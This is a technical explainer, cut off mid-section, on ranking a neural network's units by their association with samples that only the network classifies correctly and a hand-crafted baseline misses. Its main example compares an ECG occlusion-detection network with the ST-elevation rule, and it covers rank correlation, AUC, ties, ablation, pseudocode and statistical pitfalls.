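# Finding the network units behind a neural model's advantage over a hand-crafted baseline

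## The question and the ideas it needs

A neural network trained on labelled examples often classifies new cases more accurately than a rule that experts wrote by hand. But people can't read the network the way they can read the rule, so they can't tell from its higher score which property of the data makes the difference. One way to look for that property is to run both on the same samples, record the output of every unit in the network, and rank the units by how strongly their output is associated with the samples that only the network classifies correctly. This procedure has no settled name, but "screen" suits it because, like a medical screen, it picks out candidates that need closer tests.

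Emergency cardiology supplies a pair to think with. An electrocardiogram (ECG) traces the heart's electrical activity from twelve viewpoints, or leads, and doctors use it to look for an occlusion, a heart attack from a newly blocked coronary artery. The standard rule looks at the ST segment, the stretch of the trace between the tall spike of each heartbeat and the T wave that follows, and counts the ECG as positive if the segment stands high enough. Lindow, Nyström and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Detection of Acute Coronary Occlusion Myocardial Infarction*, applied this rule and Queen of Hearts, a neural network from the company Powerful Medical, to the ECGs of 24,511 patients with chest pain at five Swedish emergency departments. Of these patients, 467 had an occlusion. The network detected 243 of them and the rule 107, and the network also gave fewer false alarms, 237 against 504. (Three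 of the authors hold shares in Powerful Medical, though the company took no part in deciding who had an occlusion and ran its software without knowing the answers.)

One of those patients was a 68-year-old woman with an occlusion. Her ST segments fell short of the rule's thresholds, yet the network scored her trace 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1. The question is what set her trace apart from thousands of harmless ones, and which parts of the network respond to it.

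### What a hand-crafted baseline leaves out

The ST rule is a hand-crafted baseline, meaning a rule, formula or small model that works on features people chose. Such features usually come from a fixed equation. *Interpreting Deep Learning Features for Myoelectric Control* (Côté-Allard, Campbell and colleagues, 2019), a study of recognising hand gestures from the electrical activity of arm muscles, lists 56 methods for computing them. The methods fall into five groups: amplitude and power, frequency content, complexity, time-series modelling, and everything else. A gesture classifier that works on amplitude alone has no direct access to the features in the other four groups.

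This is why a hand-crafted baseline is a good comparison for a network. Its definition states its inputs, so we can list what it leaves out. The *Fifth Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction (2026)*, a consensus document of European and American cardiology societies, gives the full ST rule. The rule requires new ST elevation, measured at the point where the spike ends, in at least two neighbouring leads. The threshold is 1 mm in most leads; in leads V2 and V3 it is 2.5 mm for men under 40, 2 mm for older men and 1.5 mm for women. The rule does not cover patients with a thickened left ventricle or left bundle branch block, two conditions that distort the trace. Its inputs are therefore ST height, lead, age, sex and a check for those two conditions. It does not use the shape of the T wave or ST depression, where the segment lies too low.

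An ignored feature is a property of the input that helps with the task but that the baseline does not use. The T wave may be one. *Hyperacute T Waves Are Specific for Occlusion Myocardial Infarction* (Meyers, Simančík and colleagues, 2025) links abnormal "hyperacute" T waves to occlusion even where the ST segment is not diagnostic. *Defining "Hyperacute T Waves Without STEMI" as a Special Entity* (Khlidj, Boukheloua and Chahal, 2025) describes the score behind that result as a software calculation based on the wave's size and symmetry. The evidence is thin. A scoping review, *Evidence for Electrocardiographic Patterns Identifying Acute Coronary Occlusion*, found four eligible studies by largely the same authors. Only one defined the sign in a measurable way. It reported a specificity above 98% in 1,300 patients, but repeating the measurement requires proprietary software. Meyers and two of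 his co-authors are the three shareholders in Powerful Medical. The T wave is therefore only a sensible guess about what Queen of Hearts uses.

Whether a feature counts as ignored depends on the baseline. Lindow and colleagues also ran an extended rule, which treats ST depression in certain leads as elevation seen from the opposite side and has separate criteria for patients the short rule does not cover. ST depression therefore counts as ignored only when the network is compared with the short rule. The extended rule detected 41% of the occlusions, against 23% for the short rule and 52% for the network, but its specificity was 95%, compared with 98% for the short rule. A baseline can also use a feature indirectly. If tall T waves tend to come with raised ST segments, a rule about ST height already captures part of the information in the T wave.

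A property may also help only within the data at hand. In *Combining Deep Learning with Physics Based Features in Explosion-Earthquake Discrimination*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2022) compared a network that works on raw seismic recordings with a classifier that uses only one number, the ratio of P-wave to S-wave amplitude. They measured performance as, in effect, the chance that a random explosion gets a higher explosion score than a random earthquake. On recordings from the regions that supplied the training data, the network reached 0.99 and the ratio 0.872. In a region outside the training data, the network's performance fell significantly, while the ratio's fell only a little. Kong and colleagues warn that networks of this kind may pick up the location or timing of an event instead of a real difference in the waveform. A seismologist probably wouldn't want to add location to the formula,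 even though it is a feature the formula ignores.

### Units, activations and correlation

A screen ranks the network's units, which can be neurons or channels. A layer is one stage of the network's computation, which turns the numbers from the previous stage into new ones. A neuron produces one of these numbers, usually by adding up its inputs with learned weights and passing the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A channel is the full set of outputs from one filter in a convolutional network, which slides the same small filter over every position of a recording or image. A unit's activation is the number it outputs for a given sample. A channel has outputs at many positions, so one must first reduce them to a single number, such as their mean or maximum. The number of units varies widely between networks. The image classifier in Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), *Understanding the Role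 of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, has 512 channels in its last convolutional layer alone.

Correlation measures how closely two quantities move together over a set of samples. To compute it for an activation and another quantity, we multiply each sample's two differences from the averages, take the mean of these products, and divide it by both standard deviations. It is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, −1 on a falling one, and near 0 when there is no straight-line trend.

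Spearman correlation, or rank correlation, is ordinary correlation computed on ranks instead of values. The smallest value becomes 1, the next smallest 2, and equal values share the average of the ranks they would fill. Suppose a unit's activations on five samples are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 50, while some other quantity takes the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The two always rise together, so the Spearman correlation is 1. The ordinary correlation is only 0.71, because the activation of 50 keeps the points from lying on a straight line. In a screen, the other quantity is a record of which model was right on each sample.

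### Four outcomes and the accuracy gap

When the trained network (the learned model) and the baseline classify the same sample, there are four possible outcomes: both are right, only the learned model is right, only the baseline is right, or both are wrong. Besides the Swedish study, two smaller ones let us count the samples with each outcome. Hellerman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Occlusion Myocardial Infarction with an AI-Powered ECG Model*, ran Queen of Hearts on 451 ECGs from patients at a New York hospital whom emergency physicians already suspected of having an occlusion. Vidwans, Deo and Rao (2018), in *Audio segmentation based on melodic style with hand-crafted features*, used recordings of Hindustani vocal concerts to classify, second by second, whether the singer was performing a *taan*, a passage of very fast notes. A convolutional network took the spectrogram, a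 picture of the sound's frequencies over time, as input, while the baseline, a small classifier, used three measures of how the pitch and energy of the voice fluctuate.

| | Lindow and colleagues | Hellerman and colleagues | Vidwans and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples | 24,511 | 451 | 6,328 |
| Both right | 23,452 | 336 | 4,998 |
| Learned model only | 598 | 67 | 272 |
| Baseline only | 195 | 21 | 762 |
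| Both wrong | 266 | 27 | 296 |
| Accuracy gap (percentage points) | +1.6 | +10.2 | −7.7 |

Vidwans and colleagues publish their four counts. For the ECG studies, the counts can be calculated from the published numbers of correct and incorrect verdicts among patients who met the ST rule and among those who did not. For the New York study, only the network's high-confidence verdicts count as positive.

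The accuracy gap is the learned model's accuracy minus the baseline's. With N samples,

accuracy gap = (both right + learned only) / N − (both right + baseline only) / N = (learned only − baseline only) / N.

The accuracy gap depends only on the samples that exactly one model gets right, because those that both get right cancel out. In the Swedish data, the gap is (598 − 195) / 24,511, or 1.6 percentage points. A sample's relative accuracy is the learned model's correctness (1 or 0) minus the baseline's, so it is 1 if only the learned model is right, −1 if only the baseline is right, and 0 otherwise. The mean relative accuracy over all samples equals the accuracy gap.

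The identity implies that the gap is a poor guide to the number of cases to explain. The concert network is 7.7 points worse than its baseline but still has 272 learned-only cases. The labels there may favour the baseline, because they came from a statistical model that Vidwans and colleagues fitted to the same hand-crafted features, starting from a small hand-labelled set. Some cases also fall into their cell by a narrow margin. A 62-year-old man in Sweden with an occlusion met the ST rule, but the network gave him a score of 0.49, just below its threshold of 0.5. He counts as a baseline-only case, just as he would with a score of 0.05.

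Learned-only cases can also differ in kind. In the Swedish data, 455 of the 598 are patients without an occlusion for whom the ST rule gave a false alarm, and 143 are occlusions that the rule missed. At the New York hospital, most are missed occlusions (49 of 67), and the other 18 are false alarms. A unit that explains the Swedish gap would mostly have to respond to signs that a raised ST segment has a cause other than an occlusion. Hellerman and colleagues examined 16 false alarms that the network classified correctly at a looser confidence setting. The ST elevation came from a thickened left ventricle in six, a benign variant of the trace in five, inflammation around the heart in four and an old bulge in the heart wall in one.

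Accuracy can be the wrong thing to explain when one class is as rare as occlusions are here. Answering "no occlusion" for every Swedish patient would have been correct 24,044 times, six fewer than the network and 397 more than the ST rule. It therefore makes sense to count the outcomes separately for patients with and without an occlusion before looking at any unit.

### Three claims about a unit

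When a screen ranks a unit first, three claims about that unit each need their own evidence: that it is active where the network does better than the baseline, that it represents a feature the baseline ignores, and that it is the reason the network does better.

Testing the claim about activity only requires recording the unit's activation and both models' correctness on many samples and correlating them. Examples picked by eye are not enough. Vidwans and colleagues show the output of one channel for four seconds of singing, sorted by which system was right. They chose the channel for its large weights, and none of the four is a learned-only case, so the pictures give an idea of how the channel responds to singing but don't show whether it is linked to the network's advantage. Lindow and colleagues have plenty of learned-only cases, but the only network output they have is its final score.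 Even a strong correlation may come from a confound, a third factor that influences both the activation and the network's successes.

Testing the claim about representation requires comparing the unit's activation with an independent measurement of the feature. Slizovskaia, Gómez and Haro (2018), in *A Case Study of Deep-Learned Activations via Hand-Crafted Audio Features*, found that one neuron in a layer of 4,096 had a correlation of 0.76 with the loudness of a recording. This is fair evidence that the neuron carries information about loudness, though choosing the best match from so many neurons makes the match look somewhat better than it is. Bau and colleagues went further with unit 150 of a network that classifies scenes such as airports and kitchens. The training data had no labels for airplanes, but the unit's peak activation separated airplanes from other objects with 85.6% balanced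 accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two groups) in images the network had not trained on.

Even then, someone has to check whether the baseline measured its own features correctly. When Vidwans and colleagues looked at *taan* passages that only the network had classified correctly, the spectrograms clearly showed the oscillating pitch that the hand-crafted features were meant to measure, but the pitch-tracking software had failed there. A unit that responds to oscillating pitch might well rank high in a screen of this network, even though the baseline already uses that feature and had measured it badly.

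Testing the claim about cause requires changing the unit and seeing how the network's answers change. The simplest method is ablation, which replaces the unit's activation with zero or some other fixed value. Bau and colleagues set four of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer to zero, which respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees. The network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%, where chance is 50%. With the 20 most important units set to zero, it fell to 53.5%, while accuracy over all 365 kinds of scene fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. Slizovskaia and colleagues did not test their loudness neuron this way, so it may have no effect on the output. Bau and colleagues also found that units important to only one kind of scene tend to match nameable concepts less well than units important to many, so a unit can matter to the output without representing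 anything that people have a word for.

The ski-resort experiment has no baseline, so it measures the network's accuracy, not its advantage. To test the advantage, one would track how the ablation moves cases among the four outcomes. If a unit causes the learned-only cases, setting it to zero should turn many of them into cases that both models get wrong, and should make the network fail on a smaller share of the cases that both get right.

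## How to run the screen, step by step

No published study seems to have run this exact procedure, with a hand-crafted baseline, a recording of every unit and a ranking by the cases only the learned model gets right, but all its parts are in use. *DeepBase* (Sellam, Lin and colleagues, 2018) describes a pattern that many studies of network units follow. Researchers run a network over a test set, compute some function of the input on the same samples, and score how closely each unit's output follows that function. For example, the function might mark keywords in a database query. The screen replaces this function with a record of which model was right on each sample.

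The most similar method is probably *BehaviorBox* (2025), which looks for features that capture differences in performance between language models. It trains a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each input with a few active features, on word representations joined to the models' probabilities. Neither model is a hand-crafted rule, so nobody can list what the weaker one leaves out.

### Samples, metric and threshold

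The screen requires marking each model right or wrong on every sample, and some metrics don't provide that. The seismic study by Kong and colleagues measured the chance that a random explosion scores higher than a random earthquake. This metric compares pairs of events, so neither model is right or wrong about a single event without a threshold. If both models output probabilities, you can instead record how much more probability the learned model gave to the correct answer than the baseline did. A near miss, like the Swedish patient whose score of 0.49 fell just short of 0.5, then gets a value close to those of similar successes. But most expert rules only answer yes or no, so the comparison usually has to use right and wrong.

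Both models then classify the same held-out samples, which were used neither to train the network nor to tune the baseline. The network may have memorised its training samples, so its successes on them may have little to do with any feature. It also helps to split the held-out samples, rank the units on one part and check the top units on the other. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) recommends the same separation between the data used to describe a unit and the data used to test the description. Related samples, such as several ECGs from one patient, should stay in the same part.

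The baseline also needs a fair threshold. Suppose the ST rule required 2 mm of elevation in the leads where it now requires 1 mm. Many occlusions with 1.5 mm would become learned-only cases, and a unit that merely measures ST height would rank higher, although the baseline already uses ST height. To avoid this, one can tune both thresholds on separate data by the same criterion, such as best accuracy or equal false alarm rates. In the Swedish comparison, the false alarm rates differ, and most of the learned-only cases are false alarms that only the rule gave. A stricter rule would remove some of them but miss more occlusions. Since doctors use the published thresholds, it makes sense to run the screen with both the published and the tuned thresholds, and to distrust any unit that ranks high only with the published ones.

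### One number per unit and sample

While the network classifies the samples, a program stores the output of every unit. For a channel, it has to reduce the outputs at all positions to one number, usually the mean. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) and *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) both use the mean by default. But a short, strong response can have the same mean as a long, weak one. A channel that outputs 5 at one of 100 positions and 0 elsewhere has a mean of 0.05, and so does a channel that outputs 0.05 everywhere. The maximum separates the two, but it depends on a single position, which may be noise. For something like the T wave, which takes up only part of each heartbeat, the maximum is worth computing as well.

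Casacuberta, Suel and Flaxman (2021), in *PCACE*, object to the mean and the maximum because both discard the range of values across positions. Their method takes all the values, 676 per channel in a network for handwritten digits, compresses them, and searches for the transformation that correlates best with the network's score for a class. The search can find curved relationships that a mean would hide, but it is also more likely to find a good fit by chance. Because the transformation can bend or flip the values, a high correlation doesn't show whether the unit is more or less active on the samples in question. For a first pass, the mean and the maximum are easier to interpret.

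When samples differ in length, programs often pad the short ones with filler, which can distort a unit's mean activation. Sellam and colleagues studied a network that reads a 100-character window from a database query and predicts the next character. The units they plot stay inactive on the filler character, so a mean over all 100 positions would partly measure the length of the query. The mean should include only the real characters.

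### Scoring a unit against learned-only cases

The simplest target is yes for a learned-only case and no otherwise. Spearman correlation and the AUC both suit this target. The AUC is the chance that a random learned-only case activates the unit more than a random other sample, so 0.5 means no association and 1 means perfect separation. Bykov and colleagues use the AUC to match neurons to concepts, and note that it is equivalent to the Mann–Whitney statistic, a standard way to compare two groups by ranks. When no two samples share an activation, the Spearman correlation and the AUC can be calculated from each other.

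To see how, take *n* samples, of which *a* are learned-only cases and *b* are others, and rank them by activation from 1 (lowest) to *n*. The rank of a learned-only case is one more than the number of samples below it. Some of those samples are other learned-only cases, and over the whole group these contribute 1 + 2 + … + a, or a(a + 1)/2, to the sum of the ranks. The rest of the sum counts the pairs in which a learned-only case has a higher activation than an other sample, and there are a × b × AUC such pairs. Dividing by *a* gives the mean rank of the learned-only cases, and the same argument gives the mean rank of the others:

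mean rank of learned-only cases = b × AUC + (a + 1)/2

mean rank of other samples = a × (1 − AUC) + (b + 1)/2

difference = n × (AUC − 0.5)

The correlation between a yes/no variable and any quantity equals the difference between the two group means, times √(p(1 − p)), divided by the standard deviation of the quantity. Here p is the share of yes cases, a/n. The ranks from 1 to *n* have a standard deviation of √((n² − 1)/12). Spearman correlation ranks the target as well, but a target with only two values keeps two values after ranking, and correlation doesn't depend on their scale. Putting these together,

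rho = n(AUC − 0.5) × √(p(1 − p)) × √(12/(n² − 1)).

For example, suppose three of ten samples are learned-only cases, with activation ranks 10, 9 and 6. The other seven have ranks 1 to 5, 7 and 8. The cases at ranks 10 and 9 each exceed all seven others, and the case at rank 6 exceeds five. The learned-only case therefore ranks higher in 19 of 21 pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.905. The mean ranks are 25/3 = 8.33 and 30/7 = 4.29, and their difference of 4.05 matches 10 × (0.905 − 0.5). Multiplying this difference by √(0.3 × 0.7) = 0.458 and dividing by √(99/12) = 2.87 gives a rho of 0.65.

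A larger invented example is closer to a real screen. Of 1,000 samples, both models get 760 right, only the learned model gets 140 right, only the baseline gets 40 right, and both get 60 wrong. The learned model's accuracy is 90%, the baseline's is 80%, and p is 0.14. For so many samples the formula simplifies to

rho ≈ 2(AUC − 0.5) × √(3p(1 − p)).

A unit with an AUC of 0.70 scores 0.4 × 0.60, or about 0.24. Even a unit that activates more on every learned-only case than on any other sample scores about 0.60, because the target has two values while the 860 other samples are spread over 860 different ranks, and no straight line can account for that spread.

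This ceiling depends on p, so scores from different tasks are not comparable. The table applies the formula to the three published comparisons from the previous section. The scores are hypothetical because none of those studies correlated activations with learned-only cases.

| Data | Learned-only share | rho at AUC 0.70 | rho at AUC 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish ECGs | 2.4% | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| Concert recordings | 4.3% | 0.14 | 0.35 |
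| Invented example | 14.0% | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| New York ECGs | 14.9% | 0.25 | 0.62 |

A unit that separates learned-only cases equally well in Sweden and New York would have a rho less than half as large in Sweden, because rho depends on p. Any report of a screen should therefore include both rho and the AUC, which is unaffected by p.

A more serious objection to the AUC and Spearman correlation is that both did worse than ordinary correlation when Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 ways of scoring whether a concept such as "dog" describes a unit. In one test they removed a random half of the concept's labels, and in another they added random labels until the number doubled. A reliable score should fall in both tests. Ordinary correlation fell for more than 99% of units in each. The AUC fell for 95% of units when labels were removed but only 59% when they were added, and Spearman correlation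 fell for 64% and 49%. They also measured how consistently each score ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones for units whose function was already known. On a scale where guessing gives about 0 and a perfect score is 1, ordinary correlation reached 0.88, the AUC 0.77 and Spearman correlation 0.09.

Oikarinen and colleagues trace most of the failures to rare concepts, and the formula helps explain why Spearman correlation does so badly. The validation set of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, has 50,000 images, 50 for each of 1,000 classes. If no activations are tied, a unit that detects one class perfectly has a rho of only 0.055. A broader concept that fits the unit worse can easily score higher.

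A screen avoids part of this problem because it scores every unit against the same target. With *n* and p fixed, rho rises whenever the AUC rises, so the two rank untied units in the same order. But if learned-only cases are rare, both scores depend mostly on how the unit orders the ordinary samples, and the screen can miss a unit that responds very strongly to a few learned-only cases. In simulations by Oikarinen and colleagues, the AUC and Spearman correlation handled extra labels properly when the concept appeared in more than about 10% of inputs. The invented example is above that level and the Swedish data are far below it. For data like the Swedish ones, it is worth also computing ordinary correlation, despite its sensitivity to outliers, and looking at the units where it disagrees with rho.

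### Relative accuracy as the target

Relative accuracy is an alternative to the yes/no target. In the invented example, the yes/no target groups the 40 samples that only the baseline gets right with the 820 that both models get right or both get wrong. Relative accuracy scores those 40 samples −1, at the opposite end of the scale from the samples that only the learned model gets right.

How much this matters depends on the unit. For example, three units might each have an AUC of 0.70 for learned-only cases. In each unit, those cases would have a mean activation rank of 672.5, compared with 500.5 for all samples. The units would differ only in how active they are on the baseline-only cases.

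| Mean activation rank on baseline-only cases | rho with learned-only target | rho with relative accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 672.5 (as high as on learned-only cases) | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| 472.5 (like the other samples) | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| 328.5 (as far below the mean as learned-only cases are above it) | 0.24 | 0.26 |

The unit in the top row is active wherever the two models disagree, regardless of which is right. It may respond to unusual or borderline samples in general, which would make it a poor explanation of the network's advantage. The learned-only target doesn't distinguish it from the other two units, but it ranks lower when relative accuracy is the target.

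Relative accuracy has its own weakness, because it can pick out units that are connected to the network's failures. For example, a unit could have its 40 lowest activations on exactly the 40 baseline-only cases and be otherwise unrelated to the outcome. Its rho with relative accuracy would be 0.17, slightly higher than the disagreement unit's, but its rho with the learned-only target would be 0.03. Someone who looked through its learned-only cases for an ignored feature would find nothing special about them.

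Relative accuracy is therefore the better target for studying the accuracy gap, which also depends on the cases that only the baseline gets right. To study what the baseline misses, the learned-only target is more suitable. Running both takes very little extra compute once the activations are on disk. Either target can mix different kinds of success, such as the detected occlusions and the avoided false alarms in the Swedish data. A unit that is active on one kind may be inactive on the other, so one should also score the two classes separately.

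### Ties and inactive units

The formula assumes that no two samples share an activation. In many networks they do, because a common activation function, ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero. A unit may then output exactly zero on most samples. These samples share one average rank, which makes the standard deviation of the ranks smaller. Its square is no longer (n² − 1)/12 but

(n² − 1)/12 − Σ(t³ − t)/(12n),

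where *t* is the number of samples in each group of equal values. If the AUC counts a tie as half a win, the difference in mean ranks is still n(AUC − 0.5). For a given AUC, then, a unit with many ties has a higher rho.

Suppose a unit in the invented example outputs zero on 900 of the 1,000 samples. The 100 samples that activate it are 56 of the 140 learned-only cases and 44 of the 860 others, and its activations rank the two groups in no particular order. Its AUC is 0.67. The formula for untied ranks would give a rho of 0.21, but the ties reduce the standard deviation of the ranks from 289 to 150, so the actual rho is 0.40. The ties also remove the ceiling of 0.60. A unit that outputs zero on all 860 other samples and different positive values on the 140 learned-only cases has a rho of 0.996.

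AUC and Spearman correlation can now rank units differently. The mostly-zero unit has a higher Spearman correlation than the earlier untied unit (0.40 against 0.24) but a lower AUC (0.67 against 0.70). Its AUC is low because it outputs zero on 84 learned-only cases. Still, 56% of the samples that activate it are learned-only cases, compared with 14% of all samples, which makes it a good lead if the network's advantage comes from several features that each explain some of the cases. A useful printout shows both scores and the share of samples that activate each unit.

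Software may treat ties differently. Bykov and colleagues' published definition counts only strict wins, so a tie adds nothing. Read literally, it gives the mostly-zero unit an AUC of 0.39, which looks like a negative association. It gives a unit that always outputs zero an AUC of 0, which would put that unit first in a ranking by distance from 0.5.

Units that never become active can end up at the top of a ranking. Saletta and Ferretti (2021), in *Mining Program Properties From Neural Networks Trained on Source Code Embeddings*, trained 30 similar networks on Java code and scored each neuron by its highest correlation with any neuron in another network. Neurons that output zero or nearly zero on every input got the top scores because they matched each other. In a screen, a unit with constant output has no rank correlation, because the calculation divides by a standard deviation of zero.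 Many programs then return "not a number", which can end up at the top of the list if the sort doesn't handle it.

The usual solution is to set these units aside before scoring. *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (2023) omits from its results neurons whose highest activation over all images was zero. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) excludes neurons with negligible variance before computing correlations, and counts a neuron as active only if its output differs from zero by more than a small tolerance. A tolerance also helps when the activation function produces tiny values instead of exact zeros. Ranking would place 0.000001 and 0.000002 at least a whole rank apart, so it is better to set such values to zero first.

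The screen also needs a minimum number of active samples per unit, fixed before anyone looks at the ranking, to exclude units that correlate with the learned-only cases by chance because they are active on very few samples. If a unit is active on three samples and all three are learned-only cases, its rho is 0.14. With 140 learned-only cases among 1,000 samples, three samples drawn at random are all learned-only about 0.27% of the time, so among 512 unrelated units that are each active on three samples, we would expect one or two to reach that rho. Control runs are still necessary to measure how high the remaining units can score by chance.

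Zeros can also inflate a correlation when they have a trivial common cause. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note About: Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, discuss an experiment that used Spearman correlation to compare maps of pixel importance from a trained and a randomised network. With the method they examined, black pixels had zero importance in both maps whatever the network had learned, and nearly 80% of pixels in a typical image were black. They show that two lists of random positive numbers reach a correlation above 0.8 once half the entries are zero in both. A screen would have the same problem if the data included blank recordings. Most units might output zero on these recordings, and both models would presumably give the same default answer, so none of them would be learned-only cases. Sundararajan and Taly recompute the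 correlation on only the non-black pixels, and one can likewise drop the blank recordings from a screen.

### The computation and its cost

In pseudocode, the screen with the learned-only target looks like this:

```
for each held-out sample i:
    learned_right[i]  = (learned_model(i) == label[i])
    baseline_right[i] = (baseline(i) == label[i])
    for each unit u:
        A[i, u] = mean output of u over the real positions of i
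        if |A[i, u]| < tolerance: A[i, u] = 0

target[i] = 1 if learned_right[i] and not baseline_right[i], else 0

for each unit u:
    active[u] = number of samples with A[i, u] != 0
    if A[:, u] is constant or active[u] < minimum: set u aside
    else:
        r      = ranks of A[:, u], equal values sharing their mean rank
        rho[u] = ordinary correlation of r with target
        auc[u] = 0.5 + (mean r where target = 1
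                        - mean r where target = 0) / n

sort the remaining units by |rho[u]|, largest first
print u, rho[u] with its sign, auc[u], active[u]
```

For relative accuracy, the target becomes learned_right minus baseline_right, and one ranks it before computing the correlation. The auc line then no longer applies.

Running the network usually takes most of the time, and the ranking is fast. According to *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), one Spearman correlation over 802,816 values takes about a third of a second. With as many samples as in the Swedish study, a 512-channel layer produces about 12.5 million activations, so scoring them at that speed would take around five seconds. Stored as four-byte numbers, the activations fill 50 megabytes.

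Memory becomes a problem when every position counts as a sample. Sellam and colleagues give an example in which a small network's 128 activations per character, recorded over 6.2 million characters of text, take up 3.1 gigabytes. Their system saves time by processing the data in blocks and stopping once the scores have settled. This works well for ordinary correlation, which needs only running sums. Spearman correlation needs the rank of each activation among all the others, so for a very large dataset it is simpler to draw a random subset of samples and keep all their activations.

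### Reading the ranking

The pseudocode sorts by absolute value and keeps the sign because low activation can be informative too. *Do LLMs Signal When They're Right?* (2025) reports that language models activate substantially fewer neurons when they answer correctly than when they answer incorrectly. In the ECG example, if the network detects missed occlusions by their abnormal T waves, a unit that responds to normal T waves would have a negative score. Sorting by the signed score would put that unit at the bottom of the list, although it carries nearly the same information as a unit that responds to abnormal T waves.

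Scores can be compared across units partly because correlation ignores scale, so a unit with outputs in the thousands has no advantage over one with outputs below 1. *Convergent Learning* (2015), an early study of whether different networks learn the same units, used correlation for this reason.

The top of the list will often contain several versions of one unit. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) examines 22 neurons that a sparse regression had picked out in the language model Gemma 3 4B as signs of false answers over three question-answering datasets. Of these, 19 had a correlation above 0.7, positive or negative, with some other candidate. When the regression's penalty was changed, at most a quarter of the original neurons remained among the top ones. Because a regression fits all units together, it has to choose between near copies more or less arbitrarily. The screen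 scores each unit separately, so near copies all appear with similar scores. Computing the correlations among the top 20 or so units before looking at samples, and treating each close group as one candidate, saves work.

The last step is to look at the samples themselves, including those with lower activations. Oikarinen and Weng set each channel of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, to zero in turn and recorded how the network's accuracy and loss (a measure of its error) changed on each image. On average, the 0.2% of images that activated a channel most accounted for only 1.5% of its total effect, the top 10% for 31%, and the top half for 77%. Lower activations can also correspond to different content. One channel responded to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones.

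In the invented example, one could sort the 1,000 samples by a unit's activation, divide them into ten bands of 100, and draw a few samples from each band. Ideally, the person describing the samples doesn't know which are learned-only cases, since knowing makes it easy to see a pattern that fits. High-activation samples that are not learned-only cases deserve as much time as those that are. With an AUC of 0.70, when a learned-only case is paired with a sample that isn't one, the latter has the higher activation in three pairs out of ten. If those samples share some property with the learned-only cases, such as a noisy recording or one particular hospital, the unit may be responding only to that property.

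## What can produce a high score without an ignored feature

A unit can rank at the top without responding to anything the baseline ignores. Some causes come from the data, but one is built into the score.

### Activity where the baseline fails

Covariance is correlation before the division by the standard deviations. Let r be the rank of a unit's activation on a sample, L the learned model's correctness (1 or 0) and B the baseline's. Relative accuracy is L − B, and the covariance with a difference is the difference of the covariances:

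cov(r, L − B) = cov(r, L) − cov(r, B).

Because of the minus sign, a unit gains score by being active where the baseline fails, whether or not the learned model succeeds there.

In the invented example of 1,000 samples, the baseline gets 200 wrong: the 140 learned-only cases and the 60 that both models get wrong. Suppose a unit is more active on these 200 than on the other 800, with an AUC of 0.70, but doesn't distinguish the 140 from the 60. Its mean rank is then 660.5 on the baseline's errors and 460.5 on the rest, so its covariance with B is −0.2 × 0.8 × 200 = −32. Its covariance with L is −8, because 60 of the learned model's 100 errors are among the 200 samples where the unit is more active. The unit therefore tends to be more active where the learned model fails, but its covariance with relative accuracy is positive, at −8 + 32 = 24.

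The table compares it with two other units. One is the unit from the previous section, which has an AUC of 0.70 for learned-only cases and does not distinguish among the remaining samples. The other separates the learned model's 900 successes from its 100 errors equally well.

| What the unit tracks, with an AUC of 0.70 | cov(r, L) | cov(r, B) | cov(r, L − B) | rho with relative accuracy | rho with learned-only target |
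|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The baseline's errors | −8.0 | −32.0 | 24.0 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Learned-only cases | 2.8 | −22.4 | 25.2 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| The learned model's successes | 18.0 | 8.0 | 10.0 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

(The identity holds exactly for plain relative accuracy. Rho first replaces the values −1, 0 and 1 by ranks, which changes their spacing a little.)

In this example, the screen mostly detects baseline failure. The unit that tracks the baseline's errors scores almost as high as the one we are looking for, whichever target we use, while the unit that tracks the learned model's successes scores very low.

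Medical statisticians know the problem from studies that subtract a patient's score before treatment from the score afterwards and then correlate the change with the starting score. *How to Test the Association Between Baseline Performance Level* calls it mathematical coupling, since the starting score contributes to both sides of the correlation. *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score* gives a formula for its size. Translated to the screen, with k for the correlation between L and B and s for a standard deviation, it reads

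corr(L − B, B) = (k × s(L) − s(B)) / √(s(L)² + s(B)² − 2k × s(L) × s(B)).

In the example, k is 0.33, s(L) is 0.3 and s(B) is 0.4, so relative accuracy has a correlation of −0.73 with the baseline's correctness but only 0.40 with the learned model's. If the two models' successes were unrelated, the correlation with the baseline's correctness would be −0.8.

Significance tests can misclassify a unit that tracks the difference between two quantities as one that tracks only one of them, as research on the striatum, a region deep in the brain, has shown. Many studies had looked for striatal neurons that encode the value of one of two possible actions, and counted a neuron if its firing correlated significantly with exactly one of the two values. In *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018) simulated neurons that encode only the probability of choosing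 the first action, in a learner that computes no values. That probability varies with the difference between the two values, yet 38% of the neurons passed as encoding a single value, against 9.5% expected by chance. Their firing was so noisy that often only one of the two correlations reached significance, and the test treated the other as absent. A screen would make the same mistake if it took an insignificant correlation with B as evidence that a unit is unrelated to the baseline's errors.

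Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein suggest testing each neuron against both the sum and the difference of the values, which cut the share of false identifications to 5%. The two tests are independent only if the two quantities being added and subtracted have equal variance. In our example, L and B have variances of 0.09 and 0.16, so their sum and difference are correlated (−0.30). For a screen, it is simpler to compare the four outcome groups directly, as described below.

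### Units that only detect the class

A good classifier will contain units that respond to the class itself, especially in its last layers, because it was trained to tell the classes apart. Such a unit gets a high score whenever learned-only cases are more common in one class.

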